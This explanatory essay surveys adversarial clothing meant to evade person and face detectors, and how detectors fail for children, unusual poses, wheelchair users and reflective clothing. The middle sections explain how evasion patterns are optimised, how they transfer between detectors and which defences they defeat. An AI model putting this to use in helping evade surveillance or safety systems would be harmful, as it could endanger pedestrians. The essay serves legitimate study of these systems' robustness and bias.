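Cap_able's published tests don't show that the clothes defeat facial recognition, though many articles report that they do. A person detector draws a box around a body, while a face detector draws one around a face. A face-recognition model then converts the face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists from known faces. Developers often use a different model for each of these steps. COCO has a label for people but none for faces, so a YOLO model trained on it can't detect or identify faces.

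The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* gives the usual argument for the claim, which is that the software finds the people in a scene before analysing their faces, so it never examines the face of someone it has labelled "dog". That would hold for a system built this way, but a face detector can also search the whole picture directly, and the Manifesto Collection leaves the face uncovered. Cone Magazine acknowledges that cameras can still recognise a wearer when only the face is in the frame.

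NtechLab, a company that makes face-recognition software, tested its software on Cap_able's demonstration video. It told Biometric Update, in *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*, that the software had detected all the faces. The article also says NtechLab's algorithms can "easily identify" the people, but the company is quoted only as saying that it detected faces, not that it matched them to names. NtechLab has a commercial interest in the result, but the test is still direct evidence against the idea that the patterns hide faces.

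The designers' claims are more modest than many of the headlines. According to their website, as quoted by Business Insider, the collection is not meant as "an invisibility cloak". Didero said in Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) that the goal is "not necessarily to 'block' technology" but to stop people from adopting it uncritically. A conspicuous jumper can do that even if every camera detects the wearer.

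### A shirt that makes the "person" box disappear

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, designed his Digital Camouflage shirt, which has blurry green and pink shapes, to stop YOLO from reporting a person at all. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt in front of a camera connected to a large screen. The software drew a green box around him with the label "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. He repeated this with the same result.

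The detector reported nothing in place of the person, so the demonstration avoids the confusion about animal labels. But Koebler held the shirt up instead of wearing it, and he doesn't mention trying a plain one. Any cloth held there hides much of the body, which could account for part of the effect. According to a caption on Weckert's own page, *Digital Camouflage* (2026), the software marks every passer-by as a person except the wearer. The page doesn't give a success rate, and some of its pictures are marked as AI-generated.

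Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a square and underground station in Berlin. He told Koebler that he doesn't know which software those cameras run, so he can't promise the shirt works against them. He claims only that it works against YOLO, and according to his page, the results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting.

He also plans to release a new pattern for every new YOLO version, which makes sense because each pattern targets a particular network. A shirt may therefore stop working when a camera's operator updates the software, and the wearer would have no easy way to find out.

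### Independent tests and Swearingen's research

The closest thing to an independent test of Cap_able's clothes is the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. A writer walked past an Imou home security camera without any special clothing and then in products from several brands. All the garments from AntiAI Clothing and four products from Yelo Pomelo prevented the camera's "human detected" alert. The same garments didn't work against a second program, which estimates the position of a person's body and limbs. The review lists Cap_able among the brands it tested but gives no separate result for it.

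One writer's test with one camera can't show how well a garment works for other people. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) describes the same weakness in academic work. The study it covers found that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or how they wore the clothes. Its researchers recommended testing with people of different body shapes and people who use mobility aids.

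Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, has run much larger tests, though on his own patterns and mostly in simulation. He presented the work at Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference. The show notes for *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition*, a Shared Security Podcast interview about the talk, describe person detection and facial recognition as different problems. His project, noRecognition, covers both. *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the research on the blog hamradio.my, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models.

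Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*. He says he has beaten every model he has tested but is still looking for one pattern that works against many at once. Whether one pattern works against many models matters for Weckert's shirt too, because a person walking through a city passes cameras that run different software.

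According to the blog, Swearingen also compares each pattern with a solid black garment that covers the same area, and subtracts the black garment's success rate from the pattern's. Koebler's demonstration had no such control. In one set of simulations, a full-coverage pattern prevented detection in 148 of 240 tests against a detector taken from a commercial camera. The blog doesn't give the black garment's result for those tests, so it's unclear how much the pattern itself contributed.

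There is much less evidence from real cameras. Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) reports that testing printed fabric in front of physical cameras was still a goal in June 2026. The project's first public test, at the Def Con security conference in August, used a car instead of clothing. TechSpot reports that Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock surveillance camera. Swearingen said the test proved that the pattern works. But a jumper folds and stretches, unlike a car's panels, so a pattern that works on a car may still fail on a person.

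## Clothing patterns computed to defeat person detectors

Researchers have published tests of adversarial clothing since 2019, and many include control garments, which the evidence on commercial knitwear lacks. The best recent outfits make a chosen detector miss the wearer in most frames of a real video. The control garments mostly have little effect, even though some look just as strange.

### How researchers compute a pattern

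In ordinary training, the pictures stay fixed and an optimiser adjusts the detector's weights. To compute an adversarial pattern, researchers do the reverse. They freeze the weights, place the pattern on pictures of people, and adjust its colours so that the detector's "person" scores fall. One general formula covers most of the methods:

choose P to minimise: average over x and t of S(R(x, P, t)) + λ · g(P)

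- P is the pattern, meaning the colour at every point of the cloth.
- x is a scene with a person in it, and t is a random set of viewing conditions, such as the angle, distance, lighting and folds.
- R(x, P, t) is the simulated picture of that person wearing the pattern under those conditions.
- S is the detector's highest "person" score among the candidate boxes on the wearer.
- g(P) is a penalty for patterns that would not survive printing, such as those with abrupt changes between neighbouring points. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

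S has to cover all the boxes because hundreds or thousands of them may overlap one person. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains that this makes detectors harder to fool than classifiers. If three boxes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the pattern lowers only the first, non-maximum suppression keeps the second, and the detector still reports a person.

Averaging the detector's scores over many frames makes the pattern work in more than one picture, but it can hide failures. An average score of 0.1 over ten frames could mean 0.1 in every frame, in which case the detector misses the wearer throughout, or 1.0 in one frame and zero in the rest, in which case it finds the wearer once. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore give more weight to the frames of a walk in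 which the detector is most confident.

Each simulated condition represents something that would otherwise spoil the pattern. Folds, for example, hide some parts of the cloth and squeeze others together. When Zhou and colleagues left out their cloth simulation, success fell from 94.7% to 58.3% in simulated videos and from 86.2% to 56.6% with real garments. But Wu, Lim and colleagues found that a simpler model of crumpling made their patterns worse, probably because it made the optimisation harder.

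Distance changes how much of the pattern's detail reaches the camera. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computed camouflage to hide people from drones. Its success rate in simulation fell from 93% to 59% when the researchers stopped varying the person's size during the optimisation.

Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and cameras change the colours again. To find out which step weakens the patterns most, Wu, Lim and colleagues made paper dolls by printing photographs of people and dressing them in small paper patterns. Although the printouts were very accurate, the dolls fooled the detector only slightly more often than life-size posters did. They concluded that the camera causes most of the drop in effectiveness between simulation and reality, through its limited resolution, processing and compression.

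### History: from a cardboard square to whole outfits, 2019 to 2023

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presented the first pattern computed to defeat person detectors, a square about 40 cm wide that a person holds in front of the body. In a simulated test, YOLOv2 detected 26% of the people it had detected without the square, compared with 87% when the square contained random noise.

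Later that year, Wu, Lim and colleagues printed patterns on sweatshirts, which hid their wearers from YOLOv2 about 50% of the time. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) were the first to model the folds of a moving shirt. Their T-shirt hid its wearer in 57% of real test frames, compared with 18% for the pattern by Thys and colleagues when printed on a shirt.

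Earlier patterns worked mainly from the front. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a pattern that repeats over the whole garment, so part of it faces the camera from any side. In a later comparison by Zhou and colleagues, it succeeded in 80.7% of simulated frames. In 2023, some of the same researchers produced AdvCaT, a pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured AdvCaT's success rate at 73.6% in simulation.

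### What counts as success

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers define detector failure differently. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) count a success when no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlaps the wearer's true box by more than 0.5. By this rule, the clothes can succeed even when the detector draws a box around only the wearer's legs, which would still show a guard watching the screen that somebody is there. Wu, Lim and colleagues reported such cases separately, as partial successes.

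A pattern's measured success can depend heavily on how much the detector's box must overlap the person to count as a detection. Yan and colleagues tested the 2022 pattern by Hu and colleagues on Faster R-CNN. It succeeded 62% of the time when the required overlap was 0.5, but only 12% when it was 0.1. So in about half of all cases, the detector reported a person but placed the box badly. On YOLOv8, the pattern succeeded about 27% of the time at either threshold.

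Most papers measure success by frame rather than by whole video, but Zhou and colleagues measured both. Their printed outfit succeeded in 86.2% of frames on average, but the detector missed the wearer throughout in only 39.6% of videos. The outfit's failures must therefore be concentrated in some of the videos.

The camera's position also affects how well these patterns work. Zhou and colleagues used cameras that looked down at angles of 40 to 70 degrees and measured a 40.8% success rate for AdvCaT, well below the 73.6% that Wang and colleagues found.

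### Recent results

Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people turning in circles while wearing them. The clothes defeated an undefended Faster R-CNN in about 96% of frames. Against nine versions of the detector with added defences, the rate ranged from 64.84% for the strongest to 98.44% for the weakest. From the front, it was above 80% for every version. The defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because less of the pattern was visible.

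This is strong evidence that such clothes can work, though the test was small. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests each came from 128 frames. The two wearers were between 178 and 188 cm tall and in their twenties, so the result is weak evidence of how the clothes would work on a child or a much heavier adult.

Wang and colleagues built a camouflage pattern from small tiles and optimised both the tiles and their arrangement. In physical tests, it defeated the detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles. AdvCaT's results varied widely with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In simulation, the tiled pattern's success rate fell with distance, from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres.

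The outfit by Zhou and colleagues includes a patterned hat. Without it, the success rate with real garments fell from 86.2% to 61.7%. The researchers suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to recognise a person. If so, a jumper that leaves the head uncovered, like the commercial ones, is at a disadvantage.

### Random patterns and ordinary camouflage

Clothing designed to defeat a detector might have a high success rate only because the detector struggles with any loud pattern, or because it often misses people whatever they wear. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. They made clothes to defeat detectors that use a normal camera and a thermal camera, and compared them with ordinary clothes and clothes with a random pattern. They sampled 5,220 pairs of pictures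 from videos of five volunteers wearing the garments indoors and outdoors.

The random patterns did no better than ordinary clothes. The table gives the share of people that the detector missed or mislabelled in this study and three others. Where the table gives a range, it covers several detectors.

| Test | Ordinary appearance | Random or unusual pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, real clothes | 9–20% | 9–22% | 61–79% |
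| Huang and colleagues, simulated, standing | 2% | 3% | 93% |
| Wang and colleagues, simulated | not given | 13% | 98% |
| Thys and colleagues, simulated square | 0% | 13% | 74% |

The second row comes from *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019). Its middle number is for a simulated person in army camouflage, a pilot's cap and snow goggles. This outfit is close to a costume, but it barely affected the detector. The largest drop in any pose was 6 percentage points, when the person was sitting. The zero in the last row is by design, because Thys and colleagues used the detector's own boxes on the unaltered pictures as the correct answers.

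Other controls suggest that strangeness alone isn't enough to defeat a detector. Wu, Lim and colleagues turned their best pattern upside down, which preserves its colours and shapes, and it performed poorly. They also tried part of Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, because it looks similar to that pattern. In simulation, YOLOv2's average precision for people was 63.6 without any pattern, 52.0 with random noise, 48.0 with a plain grey rectangle, 43.4 with the Seurat and 10.7 with the computed pattern.

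The grey rectangle impaired detection more than the noise did, even though it is visually simple. So part of the effect must come from hiding the body, as may have happened with Weckert's shirt.

By contrast, in a separate simulated test by Wang and colleagues, the detector missed a wearer of random camouflage 24% of the time from the front and 49% from one side. People may be harder to detect from the side, and the test did not include plain clothes for comparison, so it is unclear whether the camouflage contributed.

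The evidence supports only the conclusion that an unusual print on clothes of a normal cut rarely defeats these detectors. None of the controls changed the wearer's outline much. They also didn't resemble anything on the label list, so they don't show what would happen to a person in zebra stripes.

### Why most patterns cause misses

Most of these patterns make the detector miss the person entirely. Yan and colleagues distinguish "target disappearance", in which no confident box remains near the person, from "target misidentification", in which a box remains but has another label, and count both as success. Their optimisation penalises only "person" boxes, so it doesn't favour either outcome. They don't report which other labels appeared.

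Huang and colleagues tried to make the detector label people as "dog" or "bird". They computed patterns that raise the target label's score on the wearer's candidate boxes and reduce the number of good boxes. In videos of walking volunteers, the detector correctly labelled the person in only 23% of 3,693 frames. The researchers checked only whether the detector gave the true label, ignoring box overlap. Sample frames show people labelled "dog", but the researchers don't say how many failures were wrong labels and how many were misses.

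Detectors can also assign wrong labels that nobody chose. When Thys and colleagues tried to lower the "person" score alone, the detector tended to switch to another label. One of their patterns, which lowered both this score and the objectness score, came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it "teddy bear". *InvisibiliTee* (2022) describes another adversarial T-shirt. Most of its examples are misses, but one wearer is labelled "cake". Researchers disagree about whether such resemblances mean that people and detectors recognise things in similar ways.

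Thys and colleagues prefer misses for two reasons. First, misses are easier to produce. Lowering YOLOv2's objectness score reduced the share of people found to 26%, while lowering only the "person" score left it at 78%. Second, a pattern resembling a teddy bear works less well against detectors that have no teddy bear label, such as those trained on PASCAL VOC.

Being labelled "dog" is little help to somebody trying to avoid attention, because the box still shows where they are. Raising the "dog" score also lowers the "person" score in a softmax detector, such as the Faster R-CNN that Huang and colleagues attacked, but if the detector scores each class with a separate sigmoid, the pattern would still have to lower "person" itself.

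### Detectors the pattern was not made for

Researchers also test whether a pattern computed for one detector transfers to others, and the results vary enormously.

Wang and colleagues computed a pattern for YOLOv8 that succeeded 97.2% of the time against FCOS, 75.8% against YOLOv5 and 63.2% against YOLO26. Yan and colleagues' YOLOv8 pattern succeeded 79% of the time against Mask R-CNN but only 14% against YOLOv9, the next version in the same family. These results suggest that a pattern made for one detector won't reliably work better against others that share its name.

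Zhu and colleagues report the most extreme failures. In simulation, patterns computed for three detectors that combine normal and thermal images fooled the detectors they were designed for at least 99.8% of the time. The patterns fooled YOLOv11, which processed the two kinds of image separately, at most 1% of the time.

The usual remedy is to compute one pattern against several detectors at once. Zhu and colleagues did this with all four detectors, and the pattern succeeded at least 96% of the time against each. Against four detectors not used in the optimisation, it succeeded between 76% and 99% of the time. Xu and colleagues used a stricter version that gives extra weight to whichever detector the pattern currently fools least.

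Real clothes can also fool detectors they weren't computed for. The outfit that Zhou and colleagues computed for YOLOv3 succeeded in 84% of real frames against YOLOv8 and 63% against Deformable DETR. But a camera might run a detector unlike any of those tested, and these figures don't reliably predict how well a pattern would work against it.

### Defences and their limits

Some of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested alter the picture before the detector processes it, for example by smoothing sharp changes in colour or blanking suspicious regions. Others limit unusually strong features inside the network, or add a computed frame to the picture that counteracts the pattern. Another, adversarial training, includes attacked pictures in the training data so that the detector learns to label them correctly.

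The table shows how often real clothes defeated Faster R-CNN with some of these defences. The researchers computed the first outfit for the undefended detector and the second, described earlier, for three versions at once: undefended, with adversarial training and with limited features.

| Defence | First outfit | Second outfit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
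| Filtering out busy regions | 25% | 70% |
| Smoothing sharp changes | 28% | 83% |
| Computed frame | 73% | 81% |
| Limiting strong features | 95% | 98% |
| Network trained to find patterns (NAPGuard) | 96% | 96% |

Adversarial training almost completely defeated the first outfit. But when Zhang and colleagues computed clothes for the detector with this defence, the clothes succeeded 77% of the time. The defence therefore protects well against clothes whose designers didn't anticipate it, but much less against a designer who has a copy of the defended detector. Zhu and colleagues tested eight defences against their own clothes, which still succeeded at least 70% of the time.

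NAPGuard did not change the result for any of the four outfits in the study. Neither did Segment and Complete (SAC), which also uses a network to find adversarial patterns and then blanks them out. Both defenses probably failed to detect the clothes, because they were designed to find a separate patch on a person, whereas these patterns cover most of the body.

Larger patches also weaken defences that don't look for patches. Zhang and colleagues tested the feature-limiting defence by enlarging a simulated square patch on people. At the usual size, the defence raised average precision from 37% to at least 53%. The benefit disappeared when the square was 1.5 times as wide and the researchers had computed it with the defence in mind.

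A defence against adversarial clothing can also make a detector miss people whose clothes are merely unusual. In simulation, adding SAC cut Faster R-CNN's average precision for people in random patterns from 88.5 to 48.5, presumably because SAC blanked out the harmless pattern and much of the person with it.

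## People who are rare in the training pictures

The control garments in those tests barely changed the wearer's outline or posture. Without any computed pattern, eight US Marines changed both and got past a person detector from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), his book about AI and military power.

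### The Marines' test

The detector came from DARPA's Squad X programme, which aimed to warn infantry squads of approaching people. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot before it detected them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, said that "not a single one got detected".

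Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) quotes Scharre's explanation that the training covered humans walking, but not humans somersaulting or disguised as trees. This fits the somersaults well, because a somersaulting man is in full view. A detector that misses him has failed to recognize an unfamiliar-looking example of a category it was trained to detect.

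The box, by contrast, hides the men, so a detector that processes one picture at a time could hardly do better than report no person. To infer that somebody is inside, a system would have to detect that the box has moved and use the fact that boxes don't move by themselves. Training on more pictures of people in odd poses would not help with that. The man with the tree falls somewhere in between, depending on how much of him the branches covered.

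The evidence for this popular story is thin. It rests on Root's recollection, and DARPA doesn't seem to have published any logs, pictures or detection rates. The press accounts describe what five of the eight Marines did. A profile of Scharre by WashU, his old university, gives the distance as 300 yards, not 300 metres. The date is also unclear, though DARPA (2019) names Root as the manager of Squad X in July 2019. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story seemed to refer to an early prototype and that the next experiment "exceeded expectations" in a much harder environment, but gave no figures.

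The accounts also lack a control, because they don't include how often the system detected a Marine who simply walked up to it. Because two pairs worked together, there were at most six separate attempts. A system that detected 39% of such approaches would still miss six in a row 5% of the time.

Distance may also have helped the Marines. If the sensor was a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a standing man would be about 10 pixels tall at 300 metres, which is too small for most detectors whatever he is doing. At 10 metres he would be about 290 pixels tall, so distance can't explain why the system still missed the Marines at the end.

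### Children

The evidence about ordinary pedestrians is much better. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street pictures from four datasets. Two annotators labelled the clearly visible pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, 19,524 as adults and 591 as children. The researchers counted misses using the usual overlap threshold of 0.5.

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. The paper describes the miss rate for children as 20.14% higher, but the difference is 20.14 percentage points, or 85% in relative terms. The researchers compared adults and children separately for each detector on each dataset and found a statistically significant difference in 30 of the 32 comparisons.

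The averages hide large differences between detectors, as these six show:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

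CSP and PRNet, two detectors designed specifically for pedestrians, have the smallest gaps in the table, but they miss about twice as many children as Faster R-CNN does. Comparing gaps alone would therefore favour the detectors that are worse for protecting children.

At night, the average miss rate rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults. The figure for children is rather uncertain because the only dataset made up entirely of night pictures contains just 68 children.

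Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors missed children because children are small. This is a simpler explanation than a shortage of children in the training pictures. Small boxes contain fewer pixels, and the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to have small boxes whatever their age.

Separating the two explanations would require comparing children with adults who are equally tall in the picture. A child 1.15 metres tall at a distance of 30 metres is as tall in pixels as a 1.75-metre adult at about 46 metres. If a detector missed such children and adults equally often, size would explain the whole gap. If it missed the children more often, part of the gap would need another explanation, such as body proportions that are rare in the training pictures. Li and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

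To check whether the imbalance in their test data had distorted the result, the researchers randomly removed 80% of the adults, and the gap hardly changed. This makes the measurement more trustworthy, but they used the same detectors throughout, so the check can't show what would happen if the detectors were trained on more children.

How to close the gap in detecting children depends on its cause. A sharper camera would help if detectors miss children because they appear small in the image, but if the cause is their unfamiliar body proportions, the detector needs more pictures of children in its training data.

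### Which poses detectors miss

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They sorted the pedestrians by the pose of their legs and arms and the side they showed to the camera, using joints and facing directions that human annotators had already marked. With a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average. The table shows which poses they missed more often, with each pose's share of all the pedestrians in brackets.

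| Missed more often | Missed less often | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together (39%) | Legs apart or a knee bent (61%) | 6.8 |
| Both arms fairly straight (75%) | An elbow sharply bent (25%) | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side (31%) | Seen from behind (30%) | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side (31%) | Seen from the front (39%) | 3.0 |
| Seen from the front (39%) | Seen from behind (30%) | 3.3 |

A side view usually means that the person is crossing in front of the car, so this is a bad group to miss.

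The researchers repeated the tests using only people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of the total, and the same poses still came out worse. The gap for legs changed by about 0.1 points and the others by at most 1.4. This rules out tiny figures as the cause of the gaps, although the control is cruder than matching people by height because it kept everyone above 110 pixels.

Scarcity alone doesn't explain which pedestrians the detectors miss. Three quarters of the pedestrians in the test pictures had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with a bent elbow. The detectors did best on people seen from behind, the least common of the three viewing directions. The proportions in the training data may differ, but straight arms are unlikely to be rare in any large set of street photographs.

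The earlier calculation for the striped coat suggests a better explanation. When a detector misses somebody, it has usually labelled them as background. Detection therefore depends on how much more common an appearance is among people than among everything else in a street. A person with straight arms and legs together has a narrow, upright outline, like a post or a tree trunk. A bent elbow is less common among people, but few other things look like one. If this is right, an ordinary pose can be harder to detect than an unusual one.

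The effect of hiding parts of the body is consistent with this. When an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, the miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for an eye, ear or the nose. The last figure doesn't necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues' suspicion that detectors rely heavily on the head, because the eyes and nose also count as hidden when somebody faces away from the camera with their head still in view.

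Further training on CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrians in street scenes, had mixed effects on a small version of YOLOv12 pretrained on COCO. With a threshold of 0.75, the gap for legs fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points and the gap for arms from 7.7 to 4.3, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5.

### Kneeling, bending and lying down

The closest measurements of how unusual poses affect detection come from computer-generated scenes of construction workers, whose poses are less odd than a somersault. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) reports a test of a small YOLO11 detector trained on COCO and then on 200 photographs of building sites. The researchers rendered the same figures in the same scenes, first standing and then in poses taken from real footage. The share of figures the detector found fell by about 17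 percentage points.

Somebody who kneels also takes up less of the picture. To measure this effect, the researchers picked 130 figures that were clear of the picture's edges and mostly clear of other people. The drop for these figures was 29.2 points at their original size. It fell to 17.7 points when the researchers shrank the standing figures to the height of the posed ones, and to 24.6 when they enlarged the posed figures instead. Height therefore accounts for between a sixth and two fifths of the drop. The rest could come from the unfamiliar outline, or from other objects hiding more of the body, since the researchers didn't hold constant how much these objects hid.

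In the same experiment, replacing the original computer-generated people with new models, all standing, raised detection by about 17 points, as much as the change of pose lowered it. The exact figures may therefore reflect these particular models more than how well detectors find real workers.

Automatic collection of training pictures can make rare poses even rarer. The researchers' company, Gritt Robotics, uses software that finds people in site footage, estimates the positions of their joints, and discards anyone whose joints are too uncertain. Only 84 of the 3,762 people it kept, or about 2%, were kneeling, squatting or bent double. In four indirect checks, people in low poses appeared to pass the filter between 0.26 and 0.66 times as often as everybody else, though nobody has yet gone through the discarded pictures by hand. At a ratio of 0.5, a pose that made up 5% of the people found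 would make up only 2.6% of those kept. Anyone the software missed at the start never reached the filter, so a detector's failures can also keep the same kind of person out of the next detector's training data.

There is less evidence about people lying flat, although researchers identified the problem years ago. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Huang, 2017) pointed out that most pedestrian datasets show people walking normally on pavements, and collected pictures of rare and dangerous situations instead. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) presents a dataset for farm vehicles that includes people falling or lying between rows of fruit trees, with a mannequin used for safety. In the orange groves, tall grass and weeds hid much of the mannequin. A person on the ground is thus likely to be both in a rare pose and partly hidden, and a test on an open floor would not show how hiding part of the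 body affects detection.

### Wheelchair users

Most well-known street datasets can't be used to measure how often a detector misses wheelchair users. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, point out that KITTI, Cityscapes, the Waymo Open Dataset and others don't distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. COCO has no label for wheelchairs. A detector could miss every wheelchair user in such a dataset and its score would drop very little.

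Liu and colleagues made a dataset of about 28,000 pictures with nine categories of pedestrian. Graduate students acted out the scenes in a university car park with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. After training on these pictures, the best of seven detectors reached an mAP of 49.5. The very narrow categories lower this score. A detector loses points if it finds somebody pushing an empty wheelchair but labels them as pushing an occupied one, even though that mistake wouldn't cause a car to hit them. None of the students needed a mobility aid in daily life, and real users may sit, move and equip their wheelchairs quite differently.

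The equipment varies too. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) warns that software trained on pictures from the web may memorise the textures of particular devices or their backgrounds.

Gamal Aly and ElAarag (2026), in *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, trained five detectors for a crossing signal that gives slow pedestrians more time. Their dataset has separate labels for children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The best detector, a YOLOv12, missed 26% of them. The researchers give no matching figure for other pedestrians, so this figure doesn't show a gap like the one for children.

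In a simulation of 10,000 crossings, the share of pedestrians still in the road when the signal changed fell from 9.1% to 2.6%. This result is probably too optimistic for people who look least like those in the training pictures. The simulation assumes an independent 26% chance of missing a person in each frame, so the detector would miss the same person ten times in a row less than once in 700,000 attempts. A real detector that misses a woman because of her unusual wheelchair will probably miss her in the next frame too, since she looks almost the same.

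### Skin tone and the "gorilla" label

Li and colleagues also compared detection by skin tone, using a US dataset of 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. On average, the detectors missed 30.15% of the light-skinned people and 29.71% of the dark-skinned people. Three detectors showed a significant difference, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* reported a gap of 7.52% in the other direction, but that figure came from an earlier version of the study and no longer holds.

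The best-known error involving skin tone came from an image tagger rather than an object detector. In 2015, Google Photos labelled a picture of Jacky Alciné, a software developer in Brooklyn, and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas", an old racist insult. Google Photos attached labels to whole pictures so that users could search for them, and it didn't have to draw a box around anyone.

The system worked badly for the two people, though there was nothing unusual about them. People who are rare in a training dataset may be common everywhere else. Two former Google employees told The New York Times, in *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), that the company hadn't put enough photos of Black people in the training data and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Their account is plausible, but Google hasn't published the data or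 an experiment that would confirm it.

Alciné posted the picture on Twitter, and a Google engineer replied within an hour and a half. The company removed the "gorilla" label, a step that Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015) described as temporary.

Software can remove a label in different ways. The difference matters a lot for the striped coat from earlier, for which softmax gave "zebra" 0.83 and "person" 0.11.

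- If the software merely hides the word "zebra", "person" stays at 0.11. With a threshold of 0.3, the program reports nothing, so a wrong label has become a miss.
- If the developers take zebra out of the softmax, the remaining confidences have to add up to 1 again. "Person" rises to 0.67 and wins.
- With sigmoids, "person" has a confidence of 0.88 whether or not the list includes "zebra".

In all three cases, the raw score for "person" stays the same. The network has learned nothing new about people in striped coats, and it can no longer label a real zebra. The result in the second case is correct partly by luck. If "giraffe" had been the runner-up, the person in the coat would have been labeled a giraffe. This may be why Google also blocked the labels for other apes and monkeys.

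The New York Times tested Google Photos in 2023 with 44 pictures. The app found cats and kangaroos, but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app also failed on most primates. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had worked with the Photos team, agreed with removing the gorilla label, at least for a while, because few people need to search for gorillas and the insult does real damage. That seems a fair judgement for a photo album, but it would be a poor one for a car, where hiding a wrong label could leave the software with no record of an object in the road.

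Google appears to have blocked the word "gorilla" while leaving its software able to recognize the animal. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a related search tool, it did not label the animal but returned photos of other gorillas. According to a person familiar with the incident, Google's Nest security camera also mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests years later, and the company fixed the problem before customers had access to the product.

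It is unclear whether Google Photos can find gorillas today. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, June 2026) reports complaints that the app's new AI search struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block or a bad search feature. Google does still block some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got no results for "cannabis" in August but found the pictures by typing "hemp".

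## Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Clothes that pedestrians wear to be visible at night can stop a car's automatic brakes from working. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, published a test in which two popular cars didn't slow at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs. The strips were similar to those that road workers and emergency crews wear so that drivers will see them, and were not designed to defeat a detector.

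Pedestrian automatic emergency braking uses cameras, often with radar, to find a person in the car's path, and brakes if the driver doesn't. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

### The test

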